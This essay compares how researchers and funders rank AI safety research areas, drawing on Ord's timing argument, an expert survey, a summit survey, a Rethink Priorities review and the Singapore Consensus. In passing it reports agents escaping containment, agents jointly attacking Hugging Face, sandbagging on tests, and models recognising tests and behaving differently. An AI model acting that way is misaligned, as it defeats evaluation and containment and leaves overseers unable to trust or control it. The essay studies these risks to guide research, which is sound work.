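The best area to work on also depends on how much time is left. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that people see distant dangers poorly, which he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on a distant risk may find that another risk was greater, that a different approach would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If there is a 50% chance that she has chosen the right risk, a 40% chance that she then chooses the right approach, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the work, the expected value of her work is only 10% of its potential value. These percentages are invented, but Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

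He thought four kinds of work were better done early:

- **Course setting** means working out which problems matter, because a field that is going the wrong way wastes more effort the longer it continues.
- **Self-improvement** includes education and better organisation, which pay off for longer if they come sooner.
- **Growth** means raising money or recruiting people who will do more work later. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment might well produce a hundred later hours.
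- **Serial depth** matters when research has stages that people must complete in order. Five stages of two years each take ten years, however many researchers join.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. He also accepted that some early research on specific risks is needed to find out whether they are real and to make the subject respectable. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, followed by more research on specific risks.

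Ord relied on surveys in which the median dates for an even chance of roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, and the decade he was discussing is now over. By 2026 the median forecast for AGI was 2033 at the Summit on Existential Security and 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If a training programme increases the number of useful researchers by 20% a year, each researcher in 2026 becomes about 3.6 by 2033 and about 80 by 2050. Real growth would slow long before then, as Ord notes. Still, training, recruitment and projects with many stages are far more attractive to someone who expects AGI in 2050 than to someone who expects it in 2033.

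Someone who expects AGI by 2033 should prefer research that companies could use within a few years, such as better containment for agents in testing. The objection that this work is nearsighted is weaker than it was in 2014, now that agents have escaped containment. Short timelines can also favour policy, since it takes years to pass a law and set up an office to enforce it.

Someone unsure when AGI will arrive can still favour some urgent work. Preparations for AGI in 2033 have to happen before then, while many preparations for 2050 can wait until later, when more people will probably be available to make them. But this argument fails for urgent projects that have almost no chance of finishing in time.

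Ord discussed only existential risk, but his reasoning also applies to present harms. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing distant problems, is hardly a reason to delay research on wrongful arrests, which are already happening. Delay also means that more people suffer.

### Choices that the formula can't make

A donor has to decide whose harms count before calculating importance. In the last row of the first table, $100,000 does 0.08 units of good if spent on welfare software and 0.10 if spent on controlling agents. If the donor counts harm to poor people at 1.5 times the ordinary weight, the first figure rises to 0.12 and the ranking reverses again. Counting people who haven't been born could make preventing extinction vastly more important.

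A donor using the formula still has to judge which weights are right. Critch, for instance, scored each area only by its contribution to existential safety, so his 6/10 for fairness research gives no credit for helping a borrower whom a bank wrongly turns down. Someone who thinks the borrower's right to fair treatment limits such trade-offs might reject the calculation altogether.

Donors must also decide how to compare a risk that people have measured with one that they haven't. Suppose auditors have checked thousands of welfare decisions, so the importance of 2 for area B is fairly reliable. The importance of 10 for area A might average a 90% chance that the work is worth nothing and a 10% chance that it is worth 100. The formula gives the same result as if this 10 were certain. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody would choose B even when A has the higher expected value,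 while one who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might choose A even when its expected value is lower.

Donors have good reason to reduce speculative estimates before comparing them. If a donor makes rough guesses about 50 areas and funds the one with the highest estimate, that area probably came first partly because its estimate was too high. But leaving speculative risks out altogether amounts to guessing that they are zero.

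Some donors avoid a direct comparison by setting up separate budgets. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded both AI safety and global health. Each programme can then compare projects with similar kinds of benefits, but somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be.

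## What specialists rank highest and what their rankings leave out

Hardly any donor knows enough to judge a hundred research areas, so several groups have asked specialists instead. The most systematic attempt is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in May 2025. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew well. In the end 53 took part, rating about ten areas each on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, they said how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

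- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The score is the product of the two average ratings, so the maximum is 25.

### Tests come first

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People who rated importance |
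|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring LLM agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
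| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 |
| 9 | Estimating the threat from AI hacking | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 4 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |

According to O'Brien and colleagues, six of these ten areas would improve the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The three lowest-ranked areas were theoretical questions about the mathematics of deep learning, such as why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still perform well on new data.

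The exact order at the top means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 4, forecasting would have dropped from first to third. One respondent worried that better forecasts of AI's abilities would help people build more dangerous systems. Similar side effects led Critch to rate some safety research lower.

The sixth-place result is more reliable because sixteen people rated that area, more than any other, and their ratings agreed most closely. The area includes research on sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, which conceals its abilities.

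The respondents' concern about groups of agents also looks well judged. They ranked every area in that category in the top 30 more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

### Worth doing, but not for $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues single out eight other areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million and two years. Six are about security:

- controlling access to models
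- checking the supply chain of hardware and software
- protecting a model's stored parameters
- isolating the computers that a model runs on
- detecting models or training data that someone has tampered with
- stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere

The other two, getting a model to reveal what it knows and using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, could help people supervise systems that they can't easily check. A ninth area with the same problem, how LLMs reason internally, still came 12th overall because its importance score was a perfect 5.

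Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance, the same as tests for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th. That rank may be a fair guide for a foundation with $10 million to spend, but it could mislead a government. If a larger programme raised the tractability score to 4.25, the area would tie for third. O'Brien and colleagues recommend bigger, longer programmes for such work and think governments may have to pay for them.

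### Problems with the ranking

The score leaves out neglectedness, the third factor in the effective altruists' formula. A careful respondent would still take it into account, because the tractability statement concerns an extra $10 million, which buys less progress in a crowded field. But respondents saw only a short description of each area, without spending figures.

O'Brien and colleagues call the evaluation of dangerous capabilities underfunded, although AI companies, METR and government institutes were already doing this work and Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks of LLM agents alone. Only five of the 31 respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities volunteered that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle, which is weak evidence that the area is neglected.

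The five-point scale also hides large differences in importance. A respondent could reasonably give a 5 both to an area they think would remove a tenth of the danger and to one they think would remove half of it.

Each respondent rated only part of the list, so an area's rank can also depend on who rated it. If the specialists who rated weapons tests were half a point more generous than everyone else on both questions, correcting for this would move weapons tests from second place to 20th. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own research. O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but people who have chosen a field usually think it deserves money.

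The most serious gap in the final ranking is the 29 of 105 areas that O'Brien and colleagues dropped because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than LLMs. The ranking therefore doesn't compare detecting bias with weapons tests. It also leaves out audits, which Critch's scores for accountability favoured, and most of the work that someone who expects AGI to come from a design other than LLMs would want.

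The respondents' backgrounds help explain the gap. Of the 43 who described themselves, 84% were specialists in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 more people to fill thinly covered categories, but too few replied. The researchers had also deliberately left governance research off the list.

### Leaders who want more advocacy

Respondents to the February 2026 survey for the Summit on Existential Security had a wider choice and could pick up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth.

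They also rated whether people working on existential risk should do more or less work on each danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger that people use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Efforts to make the future as good as possible, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51.

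Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this risk, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. A negative answer doesn't mean that someone thinks the danger is small. One respondent explained that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected.

Others may have understood the question differently. Someone who imagines a growing budget can rate every danger higher, but under a fixed budget they have to rate one lower to rate another higher. Some papers written for the event had also promoted work on human takeover, though an organiser thought many attendees had answered before reading them.

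O'Brien's specialists and the summit's leaders therefore don't contradict each other. A person can think that testing for dangerous capabilities is the best technical research and also that the next dollar should go to lobbying.

### One review, two areas

Rethink Priorities' review of AI safety work supports the leaders less than it appears to. The group's summary mentions 34 areas and 77 organisations, and presents the neglect of policy advocacy and communication as a main finding. But Dickens, who wrote the review, says he examined only two areas in three months: advocacy about existential risk, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He chose advocacy largely because he already considered it neglected, so its neglect was closer to a starting assumption than a result.

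His argument for advocacy is still reasonable. Research on safety rules achieves nothing unless somebody adopts the rules, and he found few people who turn proposals into draft laws or take them to legislators. He also thinks most current safety work would help only if transformative AI were more than a decade or two away. Two of his four favourite projects are therefore talking to policymakers and writing legislation. But he has no background in policy, and people he respects think such advocacy backfires by default.

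Dickens's other two projects are to get AI companies to train LLMs to take animal welfare into account, and to have researchers plan for animals' welfare after AI has transformed society. He argues that if there is a 20% chance that an AI that serves humans well will be bad for animals, the next dollar probably does more good on this problem than on AI safety, because this problem receives much less than 20% as much money.

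That conclusion also assumes that the bad outcome for animals would be about as bad as an AI catastrophe and that money could prevent it about as easily. Dickens says he takes the importance of animal welfare as given, and a reviewer who didn't would have used the same facts to produce a different shortlist.

### An agenda from Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to set out what a broad group could agree on. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in April 2025. The paper sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and it excludes policy research. Because it ranks nothing, it can help a funder recognise a worthwhile project but not choose between two such projects.

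The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), added societal resilience as a fourth part of the agenda because growing numbers of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. This part includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software vulnerabilities faster, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

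In 2025 mental health was one item in a list of subjects for field studies. In 2026, after suicides involving LLMs, it became one of seven policy areas, alongside child safety and loss of control. Casper and colleagues want researchers to measure how often models reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and to test the models' effects on mental health in small trials before wider release, as drug companies do. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both fear a catastrophe, sat on the steering committee. On this agenda, at least, attention to a present harm grew while loss of control remained a priority. This is only mild evidence about funding, because it is easier to add a topic to an agenda than to increase a budget.

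The 2026 edition also complicates O'Brien's ranking. Citing that year's International AI Safety Report, Casper and colleagues say that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, concluded that its tests of one Anthropic model couldn't provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned. More tests of the existing kind are therefore worth less than O'Brien's respondents may have thought in early 2025, and research on tests that models can't recognise as tests is worth more.

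Casper and colleagues think that a lack of research isn't the main obstacle to solving some problems. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature and say that companies need to adopt it. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This supports Dickens's view of advocacy better than his own rough funding estimates do, because it comes from a group that set out to list research priorities.

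### Skills and addiction

When specialists rank a list of problems, their ranking leaves out any problem that nobody put on the list. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety researchers have overlooked two such problems: addiction to chatbots and deskilling, in which people gradually lose abilities because they leave the work to AI.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety but only ten were about threats to users' cognition or mental health. Two of those dealt with addiction, and none with deskilling. They also searched technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that developers gave these subjects far less attention than hate speech, false information or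 weapons.

A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors usually publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves cite a good deal of outside research:

- In a study of 52 novice software engineers, those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, without working significantly faster.
- Doctors who had been using AI during colonoscopies became worse at performing them.
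- Among nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks, those who spent more time on it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

The last result may partly reflect lonely people using chatbots more. Chalkidis and Søgaard also concede that nobody has good data on how common AI addiction is, and it isn't yet a formal diagnosis. Their evidence that AI conferences neglect these problems is stronger than their evidence of how serious the problems are.

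Deskilling could nevertheless meet O'Brien's definition of severe harm. ChatGPT had 700 million users by mid-2025, so an average loss of about $14 each would add up to $10 billion in damage. None of O'Brien's 20 categories is about users' skills or mental health.

Chalkidis and Søgaard give five explanations for where the effort goes:

- **Regulation:** companies work first on risks that the law already covers.
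- **Corporate incentives:** accurate and inoffensive answers attract customers, whereas encouraging people to use a chatbot less does not.
- **Tangibility:** a violent image is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill.
- **Easy progress:** researchers and companies prefer problems on which they can expect quick results.
- **Research capture:** universities follow the companies' interests because the companies have the money, computing power and talent.

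Concern about AGI isn't on Chalkidis and Søgaard's list. They call the list incomplete and say it relies heavily on their own perceptions, so the omission doesn't prove that such concern has no effect. They also didn't count papers on loss of control separately, but false information and discrimination were the two largest safety subjects in their search. If other safety research displaced work on deskilling at these conferences, it was therefore more likely to be research on present harms than on extinction.

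O'Brien and colleagues rank an area higher if it promises measurable results within two years, but Chalkidis and Søgaard regard this preference as one reason why researchers neglect slow and hidden harms. Tractability should count, since money spent where nobody can make progress is wasted. But a two-year limit favours problems that researchers already know how to measure, and it would penalise a ten-year study of whether schoolchildren who use chatbots learn to write.

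Dickens, by contrast, complains that, to his knowledge, people who want to prioritise AI risks other than extinction have never estimated how cost-effective that would be. This is a fair criticism of *Brainrot*, which makes a good case that its subject is neglected but doesn't estimate how much harm a given research budget would prevent.

### Who answered, and about what

| Problem | Who makes it a priority | Who leaves it out or ranks it lower |
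|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | O'Brien and colleagues' respondents; the 2026 Consensus | Summit respondents, who put technical research tenth of 14 |
| Groups of AI agents | O'Brien and colleagues' respondents; the 2026 Consensus | Dickens, who didn't review it |
| Advocacy | Summit respondents; Dickens | O'Brien and colleagues and the Consensus, which cover only technical work |
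| People using AI to seize power | Summit respondents | O'Brien and colleagues, who had too few ratings for research on concentrated power |
| Users' mental health | The 2026 Consensus; Chalkidis and Søgaard | O'Brien and colleagues, who had no category for it |
| Deskilling | Chalkidis and Søgaard | O'Brien and colleagues; the Consensus's seven policy areas |
| Animal welfare | Dickens | O'Brien and colleagues; the Consensus's seven policy areas |
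| Discrimination | None of them | O'Brien and colleagues, who had too few ratings; the Consensus's seven policy areas |

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues and the 2025 Consensus agree on testing and on groups of agents, but they are not fully independent. Both drew on some of the same earlier surveys of the field, and at least two researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, contributed to the Consensus and gave feedback on O'Brien's survey. Many contributors to the Consensus work for AI companies, government safety institutes or groups that test models, so they know these topics well, and some would benefit from more funding for them.

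Discrimination, the harm that critics of AI most often name, is missing from the rankings partly because of how the organisers defined their subject. The Consensus covers general-purpose AI, and O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on LLMs. Facial recognition and most hiring software are narrower systems, so a specialist could consider wrongful arrests the most urgent problem in AI and have no way to report that view. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat discrimination as already getting plenty of attention.

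None of these groups asked the same people to compare research on present harms with research on extinction, so their lists can't settle the priority claim. A survey designed to do so would need to include psychologists, civil rights lawyers and welfare officials as well as computer scientists. Respondents could all rate the same five or six problems before rating those in their own field, which would show whether some groups give higher ratings in general. The survey could also state how much money each area already receives, and ask what $10 million would achieve in two years and what $200 million would achieve in ten.
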